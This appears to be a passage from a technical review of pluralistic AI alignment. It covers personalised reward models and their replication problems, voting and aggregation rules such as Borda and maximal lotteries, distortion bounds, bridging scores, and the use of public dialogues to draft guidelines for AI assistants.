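In the original results, LoRe was ten points better than a single model for new users, with fewer than four examples from each. Eldagla and colleagues found a bug that affected these figures. The released code stored preferred responses as plain text and rejected ones as lists, so brackets and quotation marks revealed which responses were rejected. They obtained an accuracy of about 98% with the bug and about 59% without it, which is no better than the pretrained reward model. They report that the discrepancy was attributed to this bug in private correspondence with Bose and colleagues. It's still unclear why the published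 figure was 71% rather than closer to 98%, but the 71% shouldn't count as evidence for personalisation.

Lee and colleagues found much smaller gains. VRF beat the single model by 2.1 points for seen users and 1.4 for new ones, while LoRe did not clearly beat the single model. Some of VRF's advantage may come from its cautious predictions rather than from anything it learned about individuals. When they trained VRF with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, its overall accuracy fell to 58.2%, below the single model's 60.1%. Testing a version with the cautious loss but the same weights for everyone would help separate the two effects.

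A harder test gave similar results. For *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) selected PRISM users and questions that seemed suitable for personalisation, and kept only pairs of responses on which five AI judges strongly disagreed. A single model fine-tuned for everyone was right 62–64% of the time, compared with 54–58% for PAL, VPL and another personalised method. The comparison somewhat favours the single model, because that model could train on all the unfiltered data. Other kinds of personalised models may do better. *P-GenRM* (2026), which uses a generative reward model, reports average gains of 2–3% over the previous best results on this benchmark.

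Eldagla and colleagues tested personalisation on 200 English-speaking Community Alignment users, whose many answers should make any benefit easier to find. The users had a median of 225 pairs each, or roughly 75 choices, since a choice among four responses produces three pairs. Reward Basis Decomposition predicted about 67% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 64% for the pretrained reward model and 61% for LoRe. But removing all the personal terms from Reward Basis Decomposition changed its accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. LoRe had memorised its training data, on which it was 99.5% accurate.

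They also trained the model on 140 of these users and adapted it to the other 60.

| Pairs from each new user | Pretrained model | Shared direction only | With personal terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 66.1% |

On PRISM, the shared direction, trained on other people's choices, was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 59.0% for the pretrained model. The new users' own choices did not help, as a user's own direction predicted their choices no better than a randomly chosen other user's direction.

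A method that can't detect individual differences would produce the same results, so Eldagla and colleagues tested theirs on artificial differences. With 60 simulated users who often had opposite preferences, personal directions were right 91% of the time, compared with 52% for a single direction. When they planted opposite preferences in two groups of PRISM users, the figures were 88% and 57%. But the planted preference was very strong. Even at the lower of the two strengths they tried, it was half as large as the entire difference between two typical embeddings. If that difference were spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions, the planted preference would be about 32 times the usual difference along any one of them. The method could easily miss weaker preferences, as Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge.

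### What a reward direction measures

People may prefer one response to another for reasons that have nothing to do with values. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses an example from PRISM in which a participant asked who the president of South Africa was. One model named Jacob Zuma and another named Cyril Ramaphosa, and the participant preferred the second answer, which was correct. That answer also included a note that the information might be out of date, so we can't tell from the choice whether the participant liked the caution.

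Ryan and colleagues distinguish preferences about content from preferences about presentation, such as style and length, and note that a choice between two responses can't show which kind mattered. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), which summarises choices as written principles, found that one group of PRISM participants seemed to want concise answers, while the principles for another group were often about giving more detail. Both findings concern presentation, though the samples were very small, with 30 pairs from one group and 80 from the other.

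Personalised style can still be useful, although we can't infer Carla's opinion of abortion from her preference for short, informal answers about it. Shenfeld and colleagues learned reward directions from simulated users with preferences such as length, and GPT-4 labelled the directions with names such as "Informal vs. Formal". They then used 15 choices from each of 28 volunteers to fit that person's weights on the directions. On 15 further prompts, the volunteers preferred the personalised response to GPT-4o's ordinary one 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57% to 77%. The volunteers may have liked the rewritten answers better regardless of whom they were personalised for, so a stricter test would have compared them with responses personalised for a different volunteer.

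People's choices can reveal their preferences about values only if the responses differ in values, and usually they don't. Zhang and colleagues asked 15,000 people to choose among responses selected to express different values, such as a religious and a secular reply to someone coping with a loss. People's choices varied widely within each of the five countries. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression. In 60–80% of cases, four answers from the same model didn't include a single traditional one, or a single one that put economic and physical security first. Someone who wanted a religious reply would have had to choose among secular ones for other reasons.

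Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4o choose which responses to PRISM prompts best fitted a particular value, and trained language models on those choices. Models trained on PRISM's original responses did little better than chance at expressing that value, but those trained on responses from a model told to write four answers representing diverse values beat the untrained model about 70–90% of the time. The labels and prompts were the same, so the difference came from the responses. This shows that a model can learn one value from suitable responses, but not that it can distinguish between users with different values.

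Community Alignment uses such deliberately varied responses, and Eldagla and colleagues still found no benefit from personal terms there, so uniform responses can't fully explain their result. Restricting the data to English may be part of the reason, since this excluded the 66% of comparisons in other languages and probably much of the cultural variation. The frozen embeddings may also contain too little information about values, or people may have chosen mainly on quality even when the responses expressed different values.

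It is also unclear what the shared direction measures. Eldagla and colleagues compared it with 11 concepts and found weak but better-than-chance matches with seven, including confidence, helpfulness, formatting and factuality. It did not match the concepts called "values" and "safety". Length doesn't seem to explain it, because choosing the response with more words would have predicted only 50.8% of the choices.

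Even the weak matches depend on how researchers define a concept. Eldagla and colleagues defined each one by having a language model write contrasting examples. When they repeated this with another language model for six of the concepts, the two versions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.67. For repetition, it was −0.25. The shared direction also varied when they fitted it separately to two halves of the users. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.37, but their scores had a correlation of 0.92. Very different directions can therefore produce nearly the same predictions, so a direction's resemblance to a concept is weak evidence that people choose based on that concept.

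A test resembling the hard triplets of Blair and colleagues would check a claim about values better than accuracy on ordinary pairs, which can be high even if a direction doesn't measure values. A direction probably measures something about values if it predicts choices between responses with the same tone and length but opposite positions, and fails to predict choices when only tone and length differ.

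### A jury of reward models

Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, wants to use low-rank reward models to make decisions on behalf of a society whose values change. Had the researchers at the 1956 Dartmouth workshop succeeded in building AI and aligned it to the values of their time, she argues, its continued use would have held back later moral change. Her method has three stages:

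1. Learn V and a set of weights for each person from a large collection of choices.
2. For each decision, have a language model write a varied set of options. A jury of personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner.
3. From time to time, ask new people a small selection of the original questions. Keep V fixed, fit weights for these people, and add them to the pool of possible jurors.

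The third stage takes few resources because it requires only a few numbers per person. Freedman tested the procedure on simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. She used six moral foundations from a psychological questionnaire (care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity) instead of learned reward directions. She set the typical weights for each century by hand, giving most of the 16th-century people high weights on authority and purity and a negative weight on equality. Each response also had a fixed score on each foundation.

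The method recovered people's preferences well from simulated choices. The fitted reward models ordered 86–91% of response pairs the same way as the true ones. Juries of 30 then voted on responses to questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. The mixed jury had ten people from each century. The next table identifies, by number, the response that won most often in 200 random draws of each jury.

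| Question | 16th century | 20th century | 21st century | Mixed, plurality or instant runoff | Mixed, Borda or Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 6 | 8 | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| Marriage | 4 | 6 | 9 or 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Witchcraft | 3 | 3 | 9 or 4 | 3 | 3 |

On two of the three questions, the mixed jury chose either the 16th century's answer or the 20th century's, depending on the voting rule. Plurality and instant runoff rely on first choices, which probably helped the 16th-century jurors because they agreed with one another more than the other jurors did. The 21st century's answer never won in the mixed jury.

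These results show how the procedure works if its assumptions hold. The simulated people chose according to the same six foundations that the reward models used, so the test could not reveal a missing one. In a real application, V would come from the first group of participants. If they all agreed on some matter, the data might not provide a separate direction for it. People who later changed their minds could then not express this through new weights, so some of the original values would remain locked in.

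Freedman also proves a bound on how far the jury can fall behind the population. Suppose the jury consists of everyone recruited in the last ω rounds, and that values change by at most δ per round. Then

distance from current values ≤ estimation error + sampling error + (ω − 1)δ / 2

With ω = 5 and δ = 0.02, the delay adds at most 0.04. A longer window includes more jurors, which usually reduces sampling error, but their views are older. The bound represents each person by the best weights available with the fixed V, so it leaves out whatever V can't express.

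She suggests that an AI system would find it harder to exploit flaws in a diverse jury than in a single reward model. But all the jurors share the same embeddings and the same V, so they can also share flaws. Reward Basis Decomposition, which Freedman co-authored, reports that users' directions on Community Alignment were nearly the same as the shared one, which raises a more basic doubt about the jury's diversity. Jurors fitted in this way to these data would cast almost identical ballots, so the voting rule would hardly matter.

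## Turning individual preferences into a collective choice

Even with a complete and correct opinion matrix, an organiser needs an aggregation rule to choose a statement, and reasonable rules can lead to different choices from the same matrix.

### One table, two winners

Suppose there are 100 people, 60 in group A and 40 in group B. Everyone in group A approves of statement X, and nobody in group B does. In group A, 33 people approve of statement Y, as do 22 in group B.

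| | Group A | Group B | Total approval | Lowest group approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement X | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Statement Y | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% |

X wins on total approval, and Y wins on lowest group approval. Total approval gives each person equal weight. Lowest group approval protects group B from a result that none of its members want, but the winner depends on how the organiser draws the groups. If the groups were two regions with the same mix of opinions, X would have 60% approval in both and win under either rule.

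Other rules lie in between. Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, use weighted p-means. For approval rates a and b in the two groups, the weighted p-mean is

(0.6aᵖ + 0.4bᵖ)^(1/p)

At p = 1 this equals total approval, and as p falls towards minus infinity it approaches the lowest group approval. Y scores 0.55 at every p. X scores 0.6 at p = 1 but falls below 0.55 once p is less than about 0.85, so giving slightly more weight to the less satisfied group changes the winner. Because choosing a single value of p is hard, Shapira and colleagues compute a small portfolio of AI policies that contains a nearly optimal one for each rule in a wide range. Here the portfolio would be X and Y, and people would still have to choose between them.

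An organiser could also add up how much people gain or lose. Suppose each supporter of either statement gains 1 unit, each opponent of Y loses 1, and each opponent of X loses 2. Y's total is 55 − 45 = 10 and X's is 60 − 80 = −20, so the organiser would reject X even though a majority approves of it. If X's opponents lost only 1 unit each, X's total would be 20 and it would win. The opinion matrix is the same in both cases because it records only who approves.

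### Arrow's theorem

Rankings contain more information than approvals, but they don't remove the problem. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow considered rules that take everyone's ranking of three or more options and return a single collective ranking. He proved that for two or more people, no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
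- If everyone ranks one option above another, the collective ranking does too.
- The collective order of two options depends only on how individuals order those two. This is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences always prevail.

Majority voting shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla rank three priorities for a budget.

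| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | railways | research | defence |
| Ben | research | defence | railways |
| Carla | defence | railways | research |

Ana and Carla prefer railways to research, Ana and Ben prefer research to defence, and Ben and Carla prefer defence to railways. Each majority is two to one, but together they form a cycle, so there is no collective ranking even though nobody is voting strategically.

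Every common rule gives up one of Arrow's conditions or changes what goes in or comes out.

| Rule | How it escapes the theorem |
|---|---|
| Majority vote on each pair | It can produce a cycle instead of a ranking |
| Borda count, plurality, instant runoff, Copeland | The order of two options can depend on a third |
| Total approval, lowest group approval | They use yes/no answers instead of rankings |
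| Sum of utilities | It uses intensities that are comparable between people |
| Maximal lottery | It returns probabilities instead of a ranking |

The Borda count gives an option one point for each option that a voter ranks below it. Suppose three people rank railways first, research second and defence last, while two rank research first, defence second and railways last. Research wins with 7 points, against 6 for railways and 2 for defence. But railways would beat either other option in a direct vote, three to two. Without defence on the list, railways would also win the Borda count.

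A maximal lottery is a random choice with probabilities set so that no other option or lottery would beat it on average in pairwise votes. In the cycle above, each priority gets a probability of one third. This is fair to all three people, but a legislature may not want to choose its budget at random.

Restricting the possible rankings can also prevent majority cycles. A latent factor model of rank one places people along a line, and their scores for any two options can change order at most once along it, so cycles are impossible (apart from ties). At rank two, cycles can occur. Collective choice can therefore be easy in a society with a single left–right divide and become harder once a second, unrelated issue matters.

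### Why votes do not measure intensity

Adding up people's utilities avoids Arrow's theorem, but the scores from a latent factor model may not be the right numbers to add. They are larger for people who agree with a statement more reliably, which isn't the same as feeling more strongly about it.

Write sᵢⱼ for how much person i actually cares about statement j, and βᵢ for how consistently that person's answers follow their preferences. The chance of agreement is then

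σ(βᵢsᵢⱼ)

In a logistic factor model, the direction of a person's vector (their list of numbers) shows which statements they favour. Its length mixes the strength of their preferences with the consistency of their answers, because votes depend on these two only through their product.

| | Strength of preference | Consistency | Fitted score | Chance of agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.5 | 6 | 3 | 95% |
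| Carla | −4 | 0.25 | −1 | 27% |

The fitted scores add up to 2, in favour of the statement, but the strengths add up to −3.5, against it. Perhaps Ana has a mild opinion and understands the question clearly, while Carla cares a great deal but finds it confusing. Asking them many more times would measure the two probabilities precisely but would not separate the first two columns.

The number of votes a person casts can also affect the length of their vector. These models need a penalty on large values in the vectors, and it shrinks the vectors of people who cast few votes. Adding up scores would then give less weight to anyone who left the consultation early.

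Researchers make assumptions to avoid this problem. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) sets the length of every voter's vector to 1. Other work assumes that everyone answers with the same consistency and that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1. These conventions are defensible and similar to one person, one vote. But they determine how much each person's feelings count, and we can't tell from the votes whether that weighting is right.

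### What one reward model does with many people's choices

A developer who trains a single reward model on everyone's choices adopts an aggregation rule, usually without discussing it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that this rule is the Borda count. The paper defines an option's Borda count as its average chance of winning against the other options, which ranks the options in the same order as the points above.

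A Bradley–Terry model fitted to pooled choices ranks options by their average win rates, assuming unlimited data, equally common pairs and a model flexible enough to give each option any reward. At the best fit, the model's predicted average win rate for each option matches the observed one. Options with higher rewards have higher predicted win rates, so the rewards follow the same order as the observed win rates.

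In the example with five voters, railways wins 60% of its comparisons. Research wins 40% against railways and 100% against defence, an average of 70%, so a reward model trained on these choices would prefer research. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) also points out that reward models can miss an option that beats every other one head to head. The result also depends on which pairs are compared. If the software draws the two options in each pair independently, research comes out on top only when defence makes up more than a fifth of the draws. A developer could therefore change the winner by generating fewer defence responses, even though defence loses to both other options.

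Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. If 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility from seeing this information and 20% gain 10, including it raises average utility by 1.2 units. But the reward model learns to favor answers that omit it, because those answers win 80% of comparisons.

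Borda count and average utility rank options in the same order if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every option. The Pell Grant case doesn't meet this condition because a minority cares about one option far more than anyone cares about the alternative.

Pooling answers can hide conflicts between instructions as well as conflicts between people. In one data set, some raters were told to choose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on the harmlessness choices scored the harmful answer higher 3.7% of the time, one trained only on the helpfulness choices 52.4%, and one trained on both 25.1%. They then trained a model to predict a spread of possible scores for each response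 instead of a single score. Ranking responses by the low end of that spread reduced the rate from 25.1% to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. This amounts to a different aggregation rule, which penalises responses that some raters would strongly reject.

### How much welfare pooled choices can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how far such a rule can fall short of the highest possible average utility. Their measure, distortion, is the highest possible average utility divided by the average utility under the rule, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 2 means that the rule can lose half of that maximum.

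In their model, each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every option and chooses x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). The same β applies to everyone. If each person makes only one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many options, no matter how many people take part.

| β | Chance of choosing an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | Unavoidable distortion | Proven upper limit for Borda |
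|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The guarantee gets worse as people answer more reliably, because the strength of their preferences can't be inferred from answers without any randomness. Davenport and colleagues described this paradox for yes/no tables.

The proof uses a population in which a minority cares intensely about one option, *a*. With β = 5, about 20% of people assign a utility of 1 to *a* and 0 to every other option, while the other 80% assign 0 to *a* and 0.1 to every other option. The minority chooses *a* over any alternative 99% of the time and the majority 38% of the time, which averages 50% across the population. Choices between the other options also split evenly. The pooled choices therefore don't distinguish *a* from the other options, even though its average utility is 0.20 and theirs is 0.08. With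 many options, any rule based on them would almost certainly miss *a*.

Maximal lotteries and Nash learning from human feedback, a training method based on them, both achieve the lowest possible distortion. Nash learning looks for a mixture of responses that no other mixture would beat on average. For large β, Borda's distortion is at least roughly β, about twice the minimum.

Real training widens the gap, because developers keep the trained model close to the original one. Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion of ordinary reward-model training can then grow exponentially with β. In their example, people mostly compare a and b with a third response, c, and rarely compare a with b. The reward model fits the comparisons with c well but gets the order of a and b wrong. If the trained model must stay too close to the original to produce c often, the outcome depends on the order of a and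 b. Nash learning keeps its guarantee in this case.

All these figures describe the worst case. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measured distortion on real preferences, using 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person, always in favour of the higher-rated coffee, and used the ratings to measure welfare. With these error-free answers the theoretical bound is infinite, but Nash learning had a distortion of only 1.28 in the group where it did worst. Serving the four coffees in equal proportions did better, with 1.12. The test may understate how much rules can differ, because it kept every method fairly close to equal proportions. It also assumed that the same rating meant the same welfare for everyone, so it did not address the problem of comparing intensities between people.

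Brodkey and colleagues' method reduced the figure to 1.08 by serving different mixtures to different groups, such as experts and parents. They prove that it matches the best possible distortion bound in every listed group simultaneously, even if the groups overlap. They also prove that distortion approaches 1 in a group whose members share a favourite. The method requires data on which groups each person belongs to. It suits a chatbot, which can answer two users differently, but a consultation on a European army has to end in one policy for everybody.

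### How many answers each person must give

Ge and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion about average welfare, also using one comparison per person. They assume that a person's utility for a response is θ · φ, where φ is the response's embedding and θ is a vector of length 1 that represents the person. They also assume that, for any direction in the embedding space, the software can present two responses whose embeddings differ in exactly that direction.

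The procedure draws a random direction q for each voter and records 1 if the voter prefers the first response and 0 otherwise. If we multiplied one voter's answer to every possible question by that question's q and averaged the products, everything at right angles to the voter's θ would cancel out. This would leave c · θ, where c is a constant that depends only on the number of dimensions. Because c is the same for everyone, the software can ask each voter a single question, average the products over voters, and divide by c to get the average voter, θ̄. The average utility of any response is then θ̄ · φ, even for responses that nobody has compared.

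This is consistent with the result about distortion, because Gölz and colleagues allow any utilities and ask only about a fixed list of options. If each person's vector has length 1, someone who cares little about option a must care about something else, and asking questions in other directions reveals what it is.

The number of voters needed is proportional to the number of dimensions divided by the square of the permitted error. If the unstated constant is 1, 20 dimensions, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence require about 6,000 voters, while 768 dimensions would require about 230,000. Fairness goals require more information from each voter because they depend on how utilities are spread around the average.

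| What the organiser wants to know | What each voter has to answer |
|---|---|
| Average utility | one pairwise comparison: which of two responses do you prefer? |
| Average utility minus a penalty for its spread | two pairwise comparisons, or one graded comparison: do you prefer the first response by more than a set margin? |
| The whole distribution of views | two pairwise comparisons, or one graded comparison at almost any margin |

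Two hypothetical populations show why one comparison can't reveal the spread. In the first, half the people support European integration, half oppose it equally strongly, and nobody cares about climate policy. In the second, people are divided in the same way over climate policy, and nobody cares about integration. Any single question that touches on both issues splits each population 50–50, so an organiser who wants to avoid dividing people can't tell which issue to avoid.

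Asking the same person two questions is enough to tell the two populations apart. In one question, the pair of responses differs by (0.8, 0.6) on integration and climate, and in the other by (0.8, −0.6). People in the first population care only about integration, so they always give the same answer to both questions, while everyone in the second population gives opposite answers.

In theory, two comparisons per voter determine the whole distribution, but estimating its details this way may require an impossible number of voters. The second moment, which measures the spread, requires a manageable number. For the third moment, which describes the asymmetry, Ge and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of voters needed that grows with (d + 1)¹¹, where d is the number of dimensions. With 20 dimensions this is about 350 trillion, before allowing for the accuracy required. The bound may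 be far too pessimistic, and with three comparisons per voter it grows only with d². Ge and colleagues also consider choosing a set of responses so that everyone likes at least one. With 20 dimensions, an error of 0.1 and utilities of at most 1, their guarantee would require 400 moments.

The graded comparison seems efficient, but it relies on wording to capture intensity. It works only if everyone means the same thing by "strongly prefer" and the two embeddings differ by exactly the right amount.

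In *Multiwinner Voting with Spatial Preferences under Incomplete Information*, Springham, Elkind and colleagues (2026) address another kind of fairness, proportional representation. If 5 statements are chosen to represent 100 people, a group of 40 is large enough to deserve two. They require that if all 40 approve of a statement that was not chosen, at least one of them approves of two or more of the chosen statements. They assume that each statement has a known position on every issue, and that a person approves of a statement if its position on each issue falls within the range that person finds acceptable.

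The software asks questions such as whether a voter would reject every project more focused on the economy than a particular one. In a large enough electorate, the average number of questions per voter grows with d log(dk), where d is the number of issues and k the number of winners, and does not depend on the number of statements. If the software can't confirm that a proposed set is proportional, it asks everyone enough questions to learn all their approvals, so the result is always proportional as long as people really have a range of positions they approve of on each issue. A latent factor model's axes would be a poor substitute for the issues, though, because their rotation is arbitrary.

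Without an assumption about how utilities relate to embeddings, a person may have to answer the same comparison several times. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) studies this for rankings of AI models. Suppose 30% of users choose model A over model B 99% of the time, and the other 70% choose it 25% of the time. A wins only 47% of comparisons. But if everyone has the same β, utility differences are proportional to the log-odds of choosing A, which are +4.6 for the first group and −1.1 for the second. The average across all users is +0.6, so A has the higher average utility.

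Log-odds can be written as an infinite sum:

log(p / (1 − p)) = Σ (pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ) / k, for k = 1, 2, 3, …

A single comparison per person estimates only the first term, 2p − 1, which can never exceed 1 however strong the preference. One of Aiyer and Shao's methods uses m comparisons per person to estimate the first m terms. In this example, the average of the truncated sums stays negative up to six terms and turns positive at seven, so seven answers per person would put A ahead, given enough people. Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repetitions needed grows with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility between two models. A more obvious method, which estimates each person's utilities within their permitted range and averages them, needs a number of repetitions that grows with 1/Δ².

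These repeated answers have to be independent. Someone who sees the same two responses seven times will probably remember what they chose, and seven identical answers would make a weak preference look strong. New prompts of the same kind might help, as long as the person's preference stays the same across them. Existing data sets usually have too few answers per person even for this. One from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three per user.

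### Different populations with the same votes

A developer could try to represent the whole range of views instead of choosing a single winner. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues train a weighted ensemble of reward models in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025). The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for any two responses, the total weight of the models that score the first higher equals the share of people who prefer it. The method needs several people's choices for each pair, but not a record of who made which choice.

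Matching these shares doesn't reveal which views people hold. Consider two populations, each divided into two equal camps.

| | Half the people | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | railways, research, defence | defence, research, railways |
| Population 2 | research, railways, defence | defence, railways, research |

The camps in each population have opposite rankings, so every choice between two priorities splits 50–50, and the pooled results are the same for both populations however many people make one comparison each. But everyone's second choice is research in population 1 and railways in population 2, so an organiser looking for a compromise that nobody ranks last would have to guess. An ensemble of two reward models that matched either population's rankings would be perfectly calibrated to both. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many mixtures of views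 can produce the same pooled choices, so they look for any calibrated ensemble rather than the true one.

Asking people for their favourite of the three would separate the populations, as in the similar example from Ouaguenouni and colleagues. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for the probit model, another standard model of choice. Pairwise choices can't show whether people who value one option highly also tend to value another, so the paper uses choices among three options.

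Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general, but an approximately calibrated one can be small. The number of reward models needed grows at most in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the average squared error in the predicted shares of people who prefer each response. Halpern and colleagues trained ensembles on four data sets, three with human judgements and one with scores from AI models. Two to four reward models were enough to match the observed shares better than the best possible single model that always predicts a unanimous choice. That is a low bar, since such a model can predict only 0% or 100%. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model, which can predict intermediate shares such as 63%, would have been a harder comparison.

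They also prove that a developer can remove reward models that disagree unusually often with the population without losing much calibration. This could keep extreme views out of the system, but it could equally remove a small minority's views, because the test detects only disagreement with most people.

An ensemble does not by itself determine the collective choice. Halpern and colleagues suggest showing users a range of answers, letting them select a viewpoint, or picking a reward model at random with probability proportional to its weight. Random selection would give group B its preferred answer 40% of the time, whereas choosing by total approval would never do so.

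Even with only two options, it can be unclear whether people hold different views that need to be represented. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) distinguishes three situations that can each produce a 50–50 result.

| Behind the 50–50 result | Two different people disagree | One person, asked twice, gives different answers | People who would abstain if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
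| Everyone wavers | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two firm camps | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The usual data provide only the first column of percentages. Asking some people twice shows how much of the disagreement is stable, and an option to abstain shows how many people have no preference. Saravanan and colleagues prove that telling all three situations apart requires both repeated questions and the option to abstain, though they tested their methods only on simulated data. Each situation calls for a different response, so a developer might average out the wavering, give the two camps different answers, or ask a better question if nobody has a preference.

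A clear majority can be just as ambiguous. When people have to choose, a 70–30 result could come from 40% who firmly prefer the first option and 60% who don't care and answer at random, even though nobody prefers the second. Neutral votes, such as those in Eurhope, could help detect this.

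## Finding statements that different groups support

An organiser who wants a statement that both sides of a dispute accept can rank statements by a bridging score, which rewards approval from people who usually disagree. The simplest bridging score is the lowest approval rate in any group:

b = min(a₁, a₂, …, a_N)

Here a₁ to a_N are the approval rates in N groups, and the organiser has to define these groups in advance. Statement Y from the previous section, with 55% approval in both groups, scores higher than statement X, which had 60% approval overall but none in group B.

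Another bridging score finds the divide from the votes themselves. It comes from Community Notes, the feature that adds context to posts on the social network formerly called Twitter. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, describe the latent factor model behind it, which codes an agreement as 1 and a disagreement as −1:

vote of person p on statement s ≈ μ + i_p + i_s + f_p · f_s

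The number μ is how readily people agree in general, i_p is how readily this person agrees, and the inner product f_p · f_s captures whether the person and the statement are on the same side. The intercept i_s is the support that remains after accounting for sides, and it is used as the bridging score. Suppose Ana's factor is 1 and Carla's is −1, ignoring μ and i_p. A statement with a factor of 0.8 and an intercept of 0.1 has a predicted agreement of 0.9 for Ana and −0.7 for Carla. For a statement with a factor of 0.1 and an intercept of 0.5, the predictions are 0.6 and 0.4. The second statement ranks higher, even if nearly all the participants are like Ana.

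### How two wrong predictions can change the winner

Remesh's software infers most of the votes, so the approval rates that go into a bridging score are partly guesses. A few wrong guesses about a small group can change which statement ranks first. Suppose a consultation has 300 participants, and the model gets every vote on two statements right, except that it counts two night-train supporters in group C as opponents.

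| | Group A (150 people) | Group B (120) | Group C (30) | Everyone | Lowest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night trains, real votes | 70% | 70% | 60% | 69% | 60% |
| Night trains, inferred votes | 70% | 70% | 53% | 68% | 53% |
| Cross-border news, real and inferred votes | 66% | 65% | 57% | 65% | 57% |

The model predicts 598 of the 600 votes correctly, and its estimate of overall approval is off by less than one point. But the two errors lower the figure for night trains from 60% to 53%, so the organiser selects cross-border news, at 57%, instead. The same two errors in group A would have lowered that group's approval rate by only 1.3 points and left the selection unchanged.

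Real margins can be even narrower. In 2023, Konya and colleagues published a screenshot from their dialogue with 273 Americans about AI and vaccine information. It shows eleven replies, each with an inferred approval rate of 55%. Each reply's lowest approval rate among the seven demographic groups shown is between 46% and 51%. Four replies tie at 51%, including one that the AI should state well-known facts from both sides and one that it should avoid the topic. In the youngest group, which had 82 members, a single inferred vote changes the approval rate by 1.2 percentage points, enough to break the tie.

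Adding more groups makes the score less reliable. Suppose a statement's true approval rate is 70% in each of 19 groups, and every estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The lowest of the 19 estimates will average about 61%. Demographic groups overlap, so their errors are not independent and the effect is probably smaller, but an underestimate in any one group can still lower the statement's score.

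Konya and colleagues suggest a more flexible score that averages the groups' approval rates aⱼ, giving each group the weight

wⱼ = e^(α(b − aⱼ)) · sⱼ^β

where sⱼ is the group's share of the population. With α = 0 and β = 1, the score equals overall approval, and as α grows it approaches the lowest group's rate. With α = 5 and β = 1, night trains would still win in the example despite the two errors, by 67% to 64%. The price is less protection for group C, whose real objections would also count for less.

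### Writing rules for AI assistants

Konya and colleagues used the lowest-group score to draft guidelines for AI assistants, as part of an OpenAI programme on democratic input. They ran the whole process three times with members of the American public, once each on medical advice, wars and conflicts, and vaccine information. Each run took about two weeks, and recruiting its participants cost roughly $10,000.

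Each run began with a Remesh dialogue among 250 or 300 people, who first learned about the issue. The software used the real and inferred votes to calculate every reply's approval rate in each demographic group. GPT-4 summarised the replies with the highest bridging scores for each question about what the policy should be, and turned them into policy clauses.

The software ranked the clauses by first finding the reply that best supported each one. GPT-4 rated the strength of that support from 0 to 1, and the software multiplied the rating by the reply's bridging score. One clause was that the AI should provide links to reputable medical sources. Its support was rated 0.8 and the reply's bridging score was 0.6, so the clause received 0.48. The facilitators chose 7 to 15 of the 30 to 40 clauses by hand.

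Experts then revised the draft. The medical policy had mentioned "trusted sources" without defining them, so doctors suggested ranking them, from the guidelines of medical societies down to individual doctors' opinions. Another 250 or 300 members of the public commented on the revised policy and gave reasons for and against it. In a final dialogue, about 1,000 recruits read these reasons and voted on each clause and on the whole policy.

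| | Medical advice | Wars and conflicts | Vaccines | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridging score of the reply in the example | – | – | 0.6 | inferred votes |
| Support for the final policy | 75% | 81% | 78% | votes |
| Lowest support in any of 19 groups | 70% | 75% | 72% | votes |
| Support among men / women | 80% / 70% | 82% / 79% | 82% / 75% | votes |
| Support among Democrats / Republicans | 78% / 74% | 85% / 77% | 87% / 72% | votes |
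| Conflicts with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights | 0 | 0 | 0 | GPT-4's judgement |

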